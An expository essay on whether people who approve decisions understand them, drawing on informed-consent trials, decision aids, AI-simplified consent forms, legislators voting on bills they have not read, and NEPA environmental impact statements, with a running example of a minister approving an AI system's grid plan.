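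A complete consent form does not guarantee that anyone has explained its contents. One study in Norvill and colleagues' review compared electronic consent forms with recordings of American surgeons' conversations about the same operations, and found that the surgeons had discussed about a third of the information on the forms.

### Video and interactive programs

Video improves understanding less reliably than its popularity suggests. Nishimura and colleagues found a pooled effect of 0.30 for multimedia, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.84, so the true average could be zero. The multimedia category was broad and included one intervention that only showed the standard consent form on a computer screen.

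Programs that require patients to do something have a better record. One Australian presentation for men considering prostate removal asked multiple-choice questions and did not continue until the patient answered correctly. Men who used it scored 78%, compared with 57% for men who had an ordinary consultation and booklet. When the consultation group then used the presentation, their scores rose by 11%. Scores in the group that used the presentation first did not improve after an ordinary consultation.

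Hands-on activity may help too. In another trial, 67 patients considering a knee injection heard the same ten-minute explanation. Those who also held a model of the knee and touched the parts under discussion scored 84%. The score was 74% for patients who watched a silent animation and 71% for those who only listened.

In the treatment trials, all eight interactive interventions that tested patients and corrected their mistakes improved comprehension. So did seven of the nine other interactive interventions and 23 of the 43 non-interactive ones. The pattern is consistent, but the trials were weak. None of the 52 had a low risk of bias, and 23 had a high risk, often because the people scoring the answers knew which patients had received the new method.

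### Discussion, quizzes and teach-back

Extra conversation can help considerably. In one trial that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed, cancer patients whom an oncology nurse telephoned after the usual consent discussion scored 83%, compared with 66% for patients who got no call. A group discussion for parents in Vellore, India, made no difference. Nishimura and colleagues give the pooled effect of extra conversation as 0.53 in their abstract and 1.03 in their results, so its size is uncertain, though both figures are statistically significant. Extra time alone may not help, since longer consultations in Leipzig made no difference.

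In a quiz with feedback, patients answer questions and get explanations for any they got wrong. In teach-back, patients describe the procedure in their own words, and the doctor corrects any mistakes and may ask them to try again. Both methods make patients recall what they have heard, and let the doctor see what the patients missed.

The largest treatment trial of these methods involved 575 American patients facing one of four operations. When a patient was ready to sign, the consent software prompted the doctor to have them repeat back key information. Patients who did this scored 71.4%, compared with 68.2% for the others. In a smaller trial, patients who had to repeat 12 key points about a spinal injection without error scored 7.4 out of 10, compared with 5.5 after ordinary consent. Patients who looked at diagrams of the same points did almost as well, scoring 7.3.

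The biggest gain came in a Finnish study of 100 patients awaiting spinal surgery. Half of them took a knowledge test, received a corrected copy and discussed it with a nurse by telephone. They later scored 21.6 out of 27, while patients who had the usual preparation scored 15.4. Some of this advantage may come from practice with the questions. The three programs added an average of 2.3, 2.6 and 21 minutes of staff time.

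The evidence for teach-back is promising but limited, and the largest trial found a gain of only three points. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* also describes the surgical literature as limited. It cites a 2021 survey in which 17% of internal medicine residents said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

A second argument for teach-back is that it reveals individual misunderstandings, whatever its effect on average scores. The Leipzig anaesthetists could not tell who had misunderstood, but a doctor who hears a patient describe the wrong anaesthetic can correct the mistake before the operation. Similarly, an AI system could ask the energy minister which regions' bills will rise under the grid plan, and withhold the approval button until she answers correctly.

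### Decision aids

A consent form usually describes a treatment that a doctor has already recommended. A decision aid starts earlier, by setting out the benefits and harms of the available options, and helps people work out which matter most to them. It may be a booklet, a video or a website.

The best evidence on decision aids comes from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. Its latest review of these aids, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised knowledge by 11.9 points out of 100, with a narrow confidence interval of 10.6 to 13.2. People who used them were almost twice as likely to understand the risks accurately, and less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. Using an aid during a consultation added about a minute and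 a half.

Part of this gain probably comes from giving people any relevant information at all, since "usual care" in some trials meant no information or a leaflet about something else. The effect also looks smaller for planned surgery. Cheng, Bansback and colleagues (2023), in *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries*, found that knowledge improved by 0.32 standard deviations, but rated the certainty of that estimate very low.

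### How long the gains last

Most gains fade within weeks or months. A video about hysterectomy raised patients' scores by 15% immediately, compared with 5% for counselling alone. The video group still scored higher on the day of surgery, but six weeks after giving consent, both groups had returned to their original scores. An app for kidney transplant candidates lost about half of its advantage by the later test. In the four trials that tested people again after one to six months, Cheng and colleagues found that the average effect of decision aids on knowledge fell to 0.10, no longer distinguishable from zero.

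The Finnish patients are an exception. Those who had discussed their test with the nurse scored 6.2 points out of 27 higher than the others when they were admitted, and still scored 5.7 points higher six months after leaving hospital. Nishimura and colleagues also found two videos that had no significant effect on immediate understanding but helped people remember more later.

Forgetting what was disclosed matters if the patient still needs it to make a decision. Someone who has had an operation no longer needs to remember the alternatives to it, but a trial participant may withdraw at any time, so she needs to remember the risks until the trial ends.

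### Do better-informed patients choose differently?

On average, decision aids hardly change how many people choose surgery. In the 42 trials where Cheng and colleagues could compare choices, 46.7% of patients with a decision aid chose the invasive treatment, compared with 47.9% of those without one. An earlier Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017), found that people with decision aids were about 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, a somewhat larger shift.

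The average can hide changes in both directions. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, decision aids appeared to make patients about 30% less likely to choose back surgery, though the estimate was imprecise. Patients who used the aids were slightly more likely to choose a hysterectomy or an operation to prevent cancer. The 2024 Cochrane review found that people who used decision aids were 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. If some patients move towards surgery and others away from it, many can end up with a more suitable treatment while the total number of operations barely changes.

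The clearest changes occur when patients might otherwise overlook a less invasive option. Many early prostate cancers grow slowly, so some men can choose active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and treat it only if it progresses. *Differences in treatment choices between prostate cancer patients using a decision aid* reports a trial in 18 Dutch hospitals. Of the men who used a decision aid, 29% received active surveillance, compared with 16% of the others. Fewer of the men who used the aid chose brachytherapy, which places radioactive material inside the prostate.

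*Decision aid and cost compensation influence uptake of PSA-based early detection* describes a trial in which a decision aid increased men's knowledge and made them less likely to take a blood test for prostate cancer. But offering to cover the cost of the test made them more likely to take it. A large majority of the men took the test.

Researchers rarely test whether patients know their alternatives. Of the 52 treatment trials, 44 tested knowledge of risks, 18 of benefits and 16 of alternatives, and only 11 tested all three along with general knowledge of the procedure. Of the 44 pre-2008 studies reviewed in *Interventions to improve patient comprehension in informed consent* (2011), 6 tested all four. Hospitals' fear of lawsuits over undisclosed risks may partly explain the focus on risks. A patient can correctly answer every question about the dangers of a back operation without knowing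 that exercise might work as well. Similarly, a minister who knew every predicted effect of the grid plan might still approve it only because nobody had shown her a cheaper one.

### Consent materials written by AI

Language models can make consent documents much easier to read, but there is little evidence so far that patients understand the new versions better. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between 2020 and 2025. Most examined the text that a model produced, and only five examined AI taking part in the consent process.

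Simplifying a text can remove important information. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes a study in which GPT-4 rewrote consent forms from 15 American academic medical centres, reducing their median reading level from grade 13.9 to 8.9. But when a model edited Korean forms for liver surgery, the sentences became shorter and reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower. In Dababneh and colleagues' study of British information on ear, nose and throat surgery, asking ChatGPT to simplify its own answers made them 44% more readable but reduced their quality score by 12%. None of the document studies in the surgical review showed that patients understood more.

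People who most need a simplified text may be the least able to notice what it leaves out. According to *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, board-certified professionals generally judged ChatGPT's simplified forms more critically than lay readers did. A clear and pleasant preview of an AI's plan could likewise satisfy a minister even if it left out something an engineer would immediately notice was missing.

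AI systems that talk to patients have produced some better results. Dababneh and colleagues report that patients with AI assistance understood the risks of a procedure significantly better than patients whose doctor led the consent process. In a trial of counselling before vasectomy, providers' ratings of how well their patients understood rose from 6.7 to 8.8, and consultations were about three minutes shorter. But providers' impressions are a poor substitute for testing patients' understanding.

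Models can also write the comprehension test. Waters (2025), in *AI meets informed consent*, describes work in which GPT-4 summarised consent forms for cancer trials and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that over 80% of people surveyed about such summaries said they understood more, though this is again self-reported. The model made errors when it went beyond the source document.

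In one study that Dababneh and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT gave excellent or nearly excellent medical information, but 37% of its references did not exist. Most of these studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so the error rates probably overstate the problem with current models. The shortage of comprehension tests is harder to dismiss, because researchers would have to test patients to find out what they learn from any model, old or new.

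### Is mandated disclosure beyond repair?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that efforts to improve disclosure are largely wasted. Their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know* covers medicine, mortgages, privacy policies and many other areas. They conclude that lawmakers should stop relying on mandatory disclosure to protect people.

They begin by arguing that failure at any of several stages can make disclosure useless. Lawmakers must identify the information people need, the doctor or company must present it properly, and the recipient must notice it, read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Many people struggle with text and numbers, and many would rather not make complicated decisions.

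Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that simplifying disclosures won't make them work, because the decisions themselves are complicated. A document short enough not to overwhelm its readers omits things they need. Even a perfect document would be one of many that people receive from banks, employers, websites and hospitals, and nobody has time to read them all. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that most people want advice from someone they trust and get little from a lot of data.

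The trials contradict the strongest version of this argument, that redesign cannot improve understanding. In Emanuel and colleagues' trial, the medium form beat the long one by nearly 14 points, and decision aids raised knowledge across 107 trials. In a 2015 review of the book, the legal scholar Ryan Bubb also argued that the best design for disclosure remains an open question.

Other results fit Ben-Shahar and Schneider's account well. The three-page form did little better than the 21-page one, as they would expect if shortening a form removes content. Even readers of the best form got about a fifth of the questions wrong. The trials also hardly address the problem of accumulation, because they typically test people on a single disclosure, and a patient who reads one form carefully for a researcher may sign the next ten without reading them.

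The methods that work best are hard to require by law. A legislature can demand a document or limit its length, as US environmental law does for impact statements, but it cannot easily make a surgeon listen to a patient's explanation. Emanuel and colleagues note that ethics committees often insist on adding standard passages to simplified forms. The passages average 463 words at an eleventh-grade reading level, and nobody has tested whether participants understand them.

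Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge disclosure mainly by whether it leads to better decisions, and the evidence on that is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found no effect of decision aids on anxiety, depression or quality of life, and the 2024 Cochrane review found no difference in regret. The Dutch prostate trial and the improved match between choices and values are evidence of better decisions.

But informing people has a purpose beyond improving their decisions. If consent covers only what a patient knowingly permits, a patient who joins a randomized trial must herself know that her treatment will be chosen at random. It is not enough for a trusted adviser to know this, even if she would have joined the trial anyway.

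Their argument is most convincing for routine forms that people meet constantly and sign in seconds. It is weaker for a single important decision, where the approver has an hour to spare and someone can question the approver and correct the answers. The grid plan could be such a decision if the minister does not have forty other plans to approve the same week.

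## How do legislators vote on bills too long to read?

Negotiators from the US House and Senate filed the final text of the 2009 economic stimulus bill at about 10:30 p.m. on 12 February. It had 175,000 words, and the House began debating it about 13 hours later. Reading it takes about 14.5 hours at 200 words a minute, roughly the speed of college students preparing for a multiple-choice test, and 21 hours at 138 words a minute, which allows a deeper understanding. Having read the version the House passed less than two weeks earlier would have helped only partly, because the text had since grown by more than 60,000 words. The House passed the final text on the afternoon of 13 February with 246 votes.

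The arithmetic comes from *Information Control* (Curry 2011), a study of how leaders run the House. Members can still vote sensibly on a bill they have not read if they follow a trusted colleague, leader or group that has read it, which political scientists call cue-taking. Experiments in one US state legislature show that cues change legislators' positions. But the people who give the cues often want the bill to pass, and in the House they also control how long other members have to check it.

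### Two documents that few members read

In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained much of President Trump's domestic programme, by a single vote. The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025) reports that the 1,037-page final version reached the floor at 10:40 p.m. Members had about eight hours to read it, or just under half a minute a page.

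Within two weeks, two Republicans who had voted for the bill objected to parts of it. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had not known that it would stop states from regulating artificial intelligence for ten years, and Mike Flood of Nebraska had not known that it would limit judges' power to hold people in contempt for violating court orders. Both said they would have voted no if they had known. On that night's count, a no from either would have defeated the bill.

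Neither provision was secret. A committee had approved the contempt measure three weeks before the vote. Democrats had objected to the AI provision repeatedly, and Brendan Boyle of Pennsylvania said he had raised it during the debate. Greene and Flood could therefore have learned about the provisions without reading 1,037 pages. But Republicans expected Democrats to oppose the whole bill, so one more objection may have seemed uninformative.

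The two members may also have been making excuses. The New York Times notes that blaming a bill's size is a convenient way to defend a vote for something unpopular, and nearly every Republican was going to vote yes anyway. The Senate, which had more time, corrected what Greene called her mistake. It voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the AI provision, before the bill became law.

The other case concerns a much shorter document, a classified 92-page estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. US intelligence agencies gave it to members of Congress in October 2002, about ten days before they voted on war with Iraq. Few senators read it, although it was short enough to read in an evening.

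Nobody knows exactly how many senators read the full intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. Jackson's FactCheck.org article, *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, quotes a 2004 *Washington Post* report that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary. In 2007 The Hill surveyed current and former senators for *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*. Twenty-two said they had read the full estimate, while 38 offices said the senator had not or could not recall. A former intelligence committee aide was certain that the number was below ten, but the committee's spokeswoman said that no record existed. Jackson suspects that 22 is too high, because by 2007 it was embarrassing to admit not having read the document.

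Those who did read it disagreed about what it showed. Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, found it full of dissent and voted against the war, as did Patrick Leahy. Pat Roberts concluded from it that Iraq had the weapons. Joe Biden, who said he had read it, voted to authorise the war. Russ Feingold, who had seen only a draft, voted no because the briefings had not convinced him.

The estimate itself was wrong. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) describes a Senate committee's finding that the estimate's main judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. The estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, although the agencies lacked the information to say so with certainty. Its claim about mobile biological weapons factories came mostly from unreliable defectors. It also reported that Iraq was vigorously seeking uranium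 in Africa, a claim that State Department analysts called "highly dubious" in a dissent in the same document.

A senator who read all 92 pages would have found these dissents, and the acting head of the CIA later admitted that the opening summary had not qualified its judgements enough. But reading the whole estimate would not have revealed that the defectors were unreliable if that information was not in it. The energy minister would face the same limit with the grid plan. She could read the whole forecast to find which predictions are marked as uncertain, but she would need another source to find errors in the predictions stated with confidence.

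### How House leaders control information

Curry argues that party leaders and committee chairs gain power over members because members depend on summaries. Leaders have more staff and know more about each bill, and members have too little time to catch up. Earlier scholars had mostly described leaders as serving their members and able to do only what the members already agreed on. Curry interviewed 30 members and staff, who described leaders limiting what members could find out and then supplying their own account of the bill.

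The process starts in committee, where the chair's staff write the draft that members will consider. They usually let other members' aides see it only the day before the meeting. Aides may take notes in the committee's office but may not leave with a copy. One aide described a natural resources bill drafted after an oil spill. The committee's rules required it to release the text 48 hours before the meeting, and members to submit amendments 24 hours before. The committee released the text 15 hours before the meeting, nine hours after the deadline for amendments.

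Once a bill leaves committee, party leaders can shorten its layover (the time between the release of the text and the debate or vote on it) and change the text at the last moment. The special rule that sets the terms of debate on a major bill may contain self-executing provisions, which change the bill as soon as members adopt the rule. Such provisions appeared in 5.7% of special rules in the 1989–90 Congress and 32.9% in the 2007–08 Congress. Leaders may use them for harmless corrections, but a member who studied the committee's version still has to find out what changed.

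Leaders also write the summaries. An aide in one party's whip office, which counts and gathers votes, told Curry, "We often cherry pick the information." During the debate over President Obama's health reform, Democratic leaders showed their members polls on the most popular provisions, because the bill as a whole was unpopular. Another aide said committee summaries were clear about what the chair supported and less clear about things that might lose votes. Staff who asked hard questions at bipartisan briefings could expect a scolding afterwards.

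Interviews can't show how common these tactics are, so in the fourth chapter of his dissertation Curry examined 275 important bills from 2001 to 2008. He measured each bill's layover, the time between the committee's report and the start of floor debate. He counted bills with the low numbers that the House reserves for the Speaker as leaders' priorities, along with every other bill on the same topics. He identified presidential priorities from the topics in each year's State of the Union address.

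| Type of priority | Average layover: priority bills | Average layover: other bills | Rewritten by a special rule: priority bills | Rewritten by a special rule: other bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's topics | 127 hours | 228 hours | 34.8% | 19.7% |
| President's topics, when his party led the House | 39 hours | 260 hours | 32.1% | 18.7% |
| President's topics, when the other party led the House | 40 hours | 191 hours | 27.5% | 16.7% |

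The most extreme case was a 2008 bill of about 100 pages on taxes and renewable energy, which lay over for two minutes.

Priority bills might move faster for innocent reasons, such as a deadline, so Curry's statistical model controlled for how close the vote was, whether the bill funded the government and several other factors. At any given moment after leaving committee, a bill on one of the Speaker's topics was still about 69% more likely to reach the floor than other bills. The difference for the president's topics disappeared when his own party led the House. Bills on the Speaker's topics covered about one more policy area than others, but were not significantly longer.

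Leaders also moved faster on subjects that attract heavy lobbying. When potential spending by interested groups rose by one standard deviation, a bill was 47% more likely to reach the floor early. Bills on subjects that received more newspaper attention moved more slowly, though that estimate was less certain. This pattern fits Curry's explanation that leaders hurry when outsiders might find something objectionable in a bill and tell members.

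These results show when leaders restrict information, but not whether doing so changes votes. To look for an effect on votes, Ban (2023), in *Information and Party Influence in the U.S. Congress*, measured how much information committees included in the reports they published from 1995 to 2021 to explain their bills. Bills with more informative reports attracted more attempts at amendment and less support from the majority party, as Curry's account predicts. Both effects were small. On average, members attempted only 0.65 amendments per bill, and 90% of the majority party voted in favour. Ban presents the evidence as descriptive, and committees may write fuller reports on bills that would have been contested anyway.

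Most members want their party's bills to pass, so party leaders are not simply deceiving them. One member told Curry that leaders hurried bills because every bill contains something to oppose. Some interviewees thought they had enough time. But members and aides also said that these tactics made them trust their leaders less, especially if their views were far from the party's mainstream. If leaders rely too heavily on members' trust, fewer members may eventually trust them.

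### The staff who write the text

It is hard to tell from a bill's text what the bill will do, even for members who have time to read it. *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman, 2013) surveyed 137 congressional staff, nearly all of them lawyers responsible for drafting legislation. They came from both parties, both chambers and 26 committees, as well as the chambers' professional drafting offices. Each answered the same 171 questions over five months in 2011 and 2012.

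The survey confirmed that members do not draft the laws they pass. It also showed that drafters knowingly ignore some of the assumptions judges make about their work. Drafters include redundant words to satisfy political interests, although judges often assume that every word in a statute adds something. Judges also assume that a word means the same thing throughout a law, but several committees may each write part of one bill without coordinating their language.

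Staff from both parties called legislative history the most important tool, after the text itself, for interpreting a statute. Legislative history is the set of documents Congress produces while considering a bill, most importantly the committee reports, which explain to other members what the bill is for and what it changes. A member with one hour would usually learn more from the report than from the first 30 pages of the bill. But the committee's chair controls what goes into the report, and the opposing party's section is usually only a few paragraphs long.

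Under the standard that Manson and O'Neill set for patients, Flood needed to know that he was voting to limit the power of the courts, but he did not need to understand the drafting of the contempt provision.

### Is it enough to rely on others?

Many legislators say that a legislature can work only if its members rely on others. For *Don't Be Silly*, Jones interviewed 49 people, including legislators, staff, officials and journalists, at the US Congress, the UK Parliament at Westminster and the Scottish Parliament in 2009. He asked whether legislators have time to read every bill before voting on it. At Westminster, 14 of 16 said no, as did 9 of 10 in Congress and 9 of 14 in Scotland.

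The Scottish result is the most informative because the Scottish Parliament passes only 10 to 20 acts a year, while Congress passes hundreds. If members there cannot read everything, a lighter workload is unlikely to solve the problem elsewhere. Members leave bills unread partly because they lack interest, as well as time. One Scottish journalist said reading was barely worth the trouble when the party had already told members how to vote.

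People disagreed more about whether legislators understand the bills. Of the ten Westminster insiders who answered, five said legislators usually do not, and three said they do only sometimes. Most Scottish insiders thought their colleagues understood bills well and credited the committees, which study each bill in detail. But one Scottish drafter said that members could not possibly understand a substantial bill and that those who thought they did were dangerous.

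Jones concludes that none of this is concerning, because legislators specialise and reading outside their specialism would take time from work they do well. He thinks critics should look instead at where legislators get their cues.

Jones's interviews support the claim that nobody reads everything, but they are weak evidence that relying on others works. Jones collected opinions and did not test anyone's comprehension, and research on medical consent shows that people judge their own understanding badly. Legislators may be even less candid than patients, since admitting ignorance could lose them votes.

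Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, avoided this problem by briefing legislators and checking whether their behaviour changed. If they already knew enough about a bill, on their own or from colleagues, a briefing should make no difference.

Zelizer worked as an intern for a bipartisan group of legislators interested in military veterans. The state, which he does not name, has a part-time legislature with few staff. His first experiment included 76 legislators and 16 bills. He met privately with each legislator to explain four randomly chosen bills, using a short written report on the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. One bill would have let students in military officer training keep a public scholarship for longer, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year.

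Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills Zelizer had explained to them and 8.1% of the others, an increase of more than 60%. Cosponsoring a bill means publicly adding one's name to it. The effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor, which everyone hears about, so Zelizer had done more than make legislators aware that the bills existed. Many legislators had therefore held back from cosponsoring because they knew too little, even though they could have asked for the same information at any time.

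One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which Zelizer pointed out in his briefings. Among legislators he had not briefed on this bill, 93% voted for it, and support was 17 percentage points lower among those he had briefed. This result comes closest to measuring whether an informed approver stops a bad proposal, but the sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the vote, so the warning was out of date. The briefed legislators may have missed the correction or stopped trusting the sponsor.

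Zelizer used a second experiment the following year to study how information spreads. Most legislators in this state share office suites. If one legislator in a suite received a briefing and the other did not, any change in the second one's behaviour should come from the first. He combined the data from both years, which gave him 2,080 legislator-bill pairs.

| Who received the briefing | Bills cosponsored | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
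|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the office | 10.4% | – |
| Only the officemate | 19.1% | 3.5 |
| Only the legislator | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Both | 19.7% | 11.8 |

The estimated effects are smaller than the simple differences for single briefings because, by chance, some of the more popular bills received more briefings. After adjusting for this, a cue from an officemate was 79% as effective as a briefing. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so the ratio is approximate.

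Cues raised cosponsorship by 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor but by only 0.3 points for bills that failed in committee. Legislators seem to ask their colleagues about a bill only when they have to decide on it, and a short layover leaves them little time to ask.

Zelizer estimates that a cue and a briefing together had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. That would mean cues leave legislators with unanswered questions, since a briefing would add nothing if the cue had already conveyed everything in it. But the estimate is based on only 88 pairs, and the unadjusted share for legislators who received both was no higher than for those who received one.

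Earlier evidence on cues was mixed. In surveys, legislators said that cues influenced between 40% and 75% of their votes, while a study of actual voting estimated about 10%. Two studies that used random assignment, including one of neighbouring offices in Congress, found no substantial effect. Zelizer's larger experiments are better evidence that cues can influence votes, at least among colleagues who chose to share an office.

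Zelizer's findings do not show that cues lead to good decisions. He measured support for bills, and a legislator can copy a colleague's position without learning anything. He also studied veterans' bills, which are unusually uncontroversial. He doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on health reform.

### When cue-taking is reliable

Legislators who rely on cues can make mistakes when the people giving the cues don't know what a bill says. In 1971 the Texas House unanimously commended Albert DeSalvo, better known as the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control and applied psychology". The sponsor had written the resolution as a prank, and the other members apparently assumed that somebody else had checked it. In 2018 West Virginia's legislators meant to give teachers a reduced pay rise but passed the wrong version of the bill and gave them the full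 one.

Legislators sometimes vote on a bill whose full contents nobody can know. Volokh's *A read-the-bill rule for Congress* describes the climate bill that the House passed 219 to 212 on Friday, 26 June 2009. Leaders replaced the committee's 1,000-page text with a 1,200-page version on Monday evening that week, then added 300 pages of amendments at 3 a.m. on the day of the vote. No complete copy existed when members voted, and the available text still had blank passages to be filled in later. Members had to rely on assurances from people who had not seen the finished bill either.

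Legislatures therefore need people whose job is to study particular subjects. The state in Zelizer's experiments once had a special committee on veterans. After the legislature abolished it, the typical House member cosponsored 4.7% of veterans' bills, down from 12.5%, with no similar fall for other bills. Members may have cosponsored fewer because they lost the colleagues who used to explain these bills to them, though other changes could have contributed.

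The person giving the cue must also want roughly what the follower wants. Ban cites research showing that a committee member's vote is a more useful guide for colleagues with similar preferences. John Kerry explained that he had read only the summary of the Iraq estimate because senior officials had briefed him personally, but those officials worked for an administration that was asking him to authorise the war. The minister would be in much the same position with the grid plan if her only summary came from the system that needed her approval.

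Large bills make it harder for legislators to know whose aims match their own. Greene agreed with her leaders about taxes and immigration but not about the power of states to regulate AI. She had one vote for the entire bill, and she could not tell from a recommendation to vote yes where she and her leaders disagreed. If the AI provision had been voted on separately, she would probably have asked different people for advice.

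Taking cues from several people helps only if they have different sources. Forty colleagues who have all read the same whip's summary provide little more information than one. In Zelizer's experiments, no legislator shared an office with a member of the other party, so cues mostly passed between people who probably already agreed. A warning from an opponent can be more valuable, but members tend to discount it, as Republicans apparently did with Democratic objections to the AI provision.

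Discussion in mixed-party groups can make information from opponents easier to trust. In a third experiment, Zelizer had a group of new legislators from both parties discuss randomly chosen bills at its meetings. Legislators normally gave less support to bills from the other party than their political views would predict, but this gap nearly disappeared for the bills the group discussed. Mixed groups also have an advantage in theory, because members with opposing views have little reason to mislead everyone in the same direction.

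### Read-the-bill rules and minimum layovers

Volokh thinks legislators should read what they vote on, and that a member who has not had enough time to read a bill should vote no or abstain. She proposes this as a norm that legislators would enforce through criticism and reputation, not as a legal requirement. To make bills easier to read, she also suggests giving members a version that marks each change to existing law.

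Her main argument is that legislators make law as well as policy. A member may support a bill's purpose without knowing anything about the rules that people will have to obey. Greene and Flood, for example, both supported the purposes of the 2025 bill but objected to specific rules in it.

Jones replies that members who read everything would have time for nothing else and would neglect the subjects they know best. He also fears that a reading rule would encourage politicians to argue about a bill's length instead of its contents. During the debate over health reform, Republicans complained constantly about the bill's length, and several later said they supported some of its main provisions.

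Volokh concedes that reading a bill is rarely enough to understand it. She quotes John Conyers, a long-serving Democrat, who asked what good it does to read a thousand pages without "two days and two lawyers" to explain them. His objection weakens the case for requiring every member to read every page. Her proposal to mark changes to existing law is better, because it would help members find the parts most likely to matter to them.

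A minimum layover is less demanding because it gives members time to read or ask for advice without requiring them to do either. During the years Curry studied, House rules required a bill to wait three calendar days after leaving committee. This could be much less than 72 hours. If a committee finished at 1 a.m. and the House adjourned and met again at 6 a.m., one of the three days had already passed.

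Curry reports that the House "almost always" waived the requirement. The special rule for a bill typically set aside nearly all procedural objections, including objections to a short layover. Adopting the rule took only a simple majority, so the majority party's leaders could ignore the requirement whenever they had the votes to pass the bill itself.

After winning the House in the 2010 elections, Republicans changed its rules to give members and the public three days to read a bill before a vote. A Republican majority still voted on the 2025 bill about eight hours after its final text appeared. Neither party has much reason to enforce such a rule against itself. Zelizer points out that senators who complained about too little time to read the 2010 health reform voted for the hastily drafted 2017 tax bill. A Democrat who complained about the tax bill had voted for the health reform.

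A layover rule would be stronger if waiving it required two-thirds of the House, since the majority party would then usually need votes from the other party. But a minority could then delay urgent legislation, or use the extra days to defeat a good bill by attacking one unpopular detail.

More time would not necessarily make members better informed, either. Flood had three weeks to learn about the contempt provision. A longer layover probably helps mainly by letting journalists, interest groups and political opponents search the text and publicise what they find. Leaders appear to believe this scrutiny matters, since they allow less time for it on bills that interest many lobbyists. But lobbyists look for what affects their clients, so a provision that harms people without a lobby could still go unnoticed.

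## Do environmental impact statements change what agencies decide?

Writing an environmental impact statement often leads a US agency to change the details of a project, such as the options it considers or the steps it will take to limit damage. Agencies less often switch to a different option, and there are few documented cases of a statement stopping a project. It is hard to measure how much the statements matter, because nobody knows what agencies would have decided without them. Outsiders typically have 45 days to comment on a draft statement, which gives them far more time to look for problems than members of Congress had with the 2025 budget bill.

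### What the law requires

Under NEPA, an agency must describe its proposal's environmental impact, any unavoidable harm and the alternatives. It must also describe how short-term uses of the environment would affect the environment's long-term productivity, and which resources the proposal would commit irreversibly. The agency must consider all this before it decides, but it may still choose the most harmful option.

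In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), opponents challenged a Forest Service permit for a ski resort in Washington State. The state's game department had warned that the valley's mule deer herd, the largest migratory herd in the state, could shrink by more than half. The Forest Service estimated a possible loss of 15%, mainly from other development the resort would attract nearby. It approved a resort with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers, the second-largest version it had considered.

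The Court held that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost, as long as it had followed the required procedure. The justices wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

Other laws do limit what agencies may choose. The Endangered Species Act, for example, forbids them to authorise anything likely to jeopardise the continued existence of a listed species. Research for an impact statement can therefore turn up a fact that blocks a project under one of these laws.

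The same case settled what agencies must do about mitigation, which means avoiding, reducing or repairing a project's harm. The Forest Service had listed possible measures, such as closing some roads while the deer were giving birth. State and local governments controlled many other measures, including limits on building in the deer's winter range. An appeals court had ruled that the Forest Service needed a developed mitigation plan before it could grant the permit. The Supreme Court held instead that an agency must discuss mitigation in enough detail for readers to judge the harm, but need not adopt any of it. If the energy minister's preview worked the same way, it could describe replanting the valley's woodland without committing the system to do it.

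### From Calvert Cliffs to Seven County

Courts turned NEPA into an enforceable duty soon after Congress passed it. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court reviewed the Commission's rules for licensing nuclear power stations. Under those rules, environmental documents accompanied each application, but the hearing board could ignore most environmental issues unless somebody raised them. The court held that the Commission had to weigh environmental costs on its own initiative throughout the process. Judges could overturn a decision if the agency had not balanced those costs in good faith, and perhaps if it had clearly given them too little weight.

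The Supreme Court later removed most of this second power. Its rulings in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) and *Strycker's Bay* (1980) established that NEPA controls how agencies decide but leaves the result to them, and the Methow Valley ruling confirmed this. According to the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an article critical of NEPA litigation, the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge.

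Challengers did better in the lower courts, where a judge who found a statement inadequate could cancel the approval that relied on it. In 2023 an appeals court cancelled the approval of an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, had written more than 3,600 pages about the project. The judges thought the board had said too little about the extra oil drilling the railway would encourage in Utah and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

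The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh described NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in his opinion, which Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* reproduces in part. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) sets out the two main holdings. Courts must accept an agency's choices about the scope and detail of a statement if those choices fall within a broad range of reasonableness. An agency may also leave out the effects of separate projects, even if it can foresee that its own project will lead to them.

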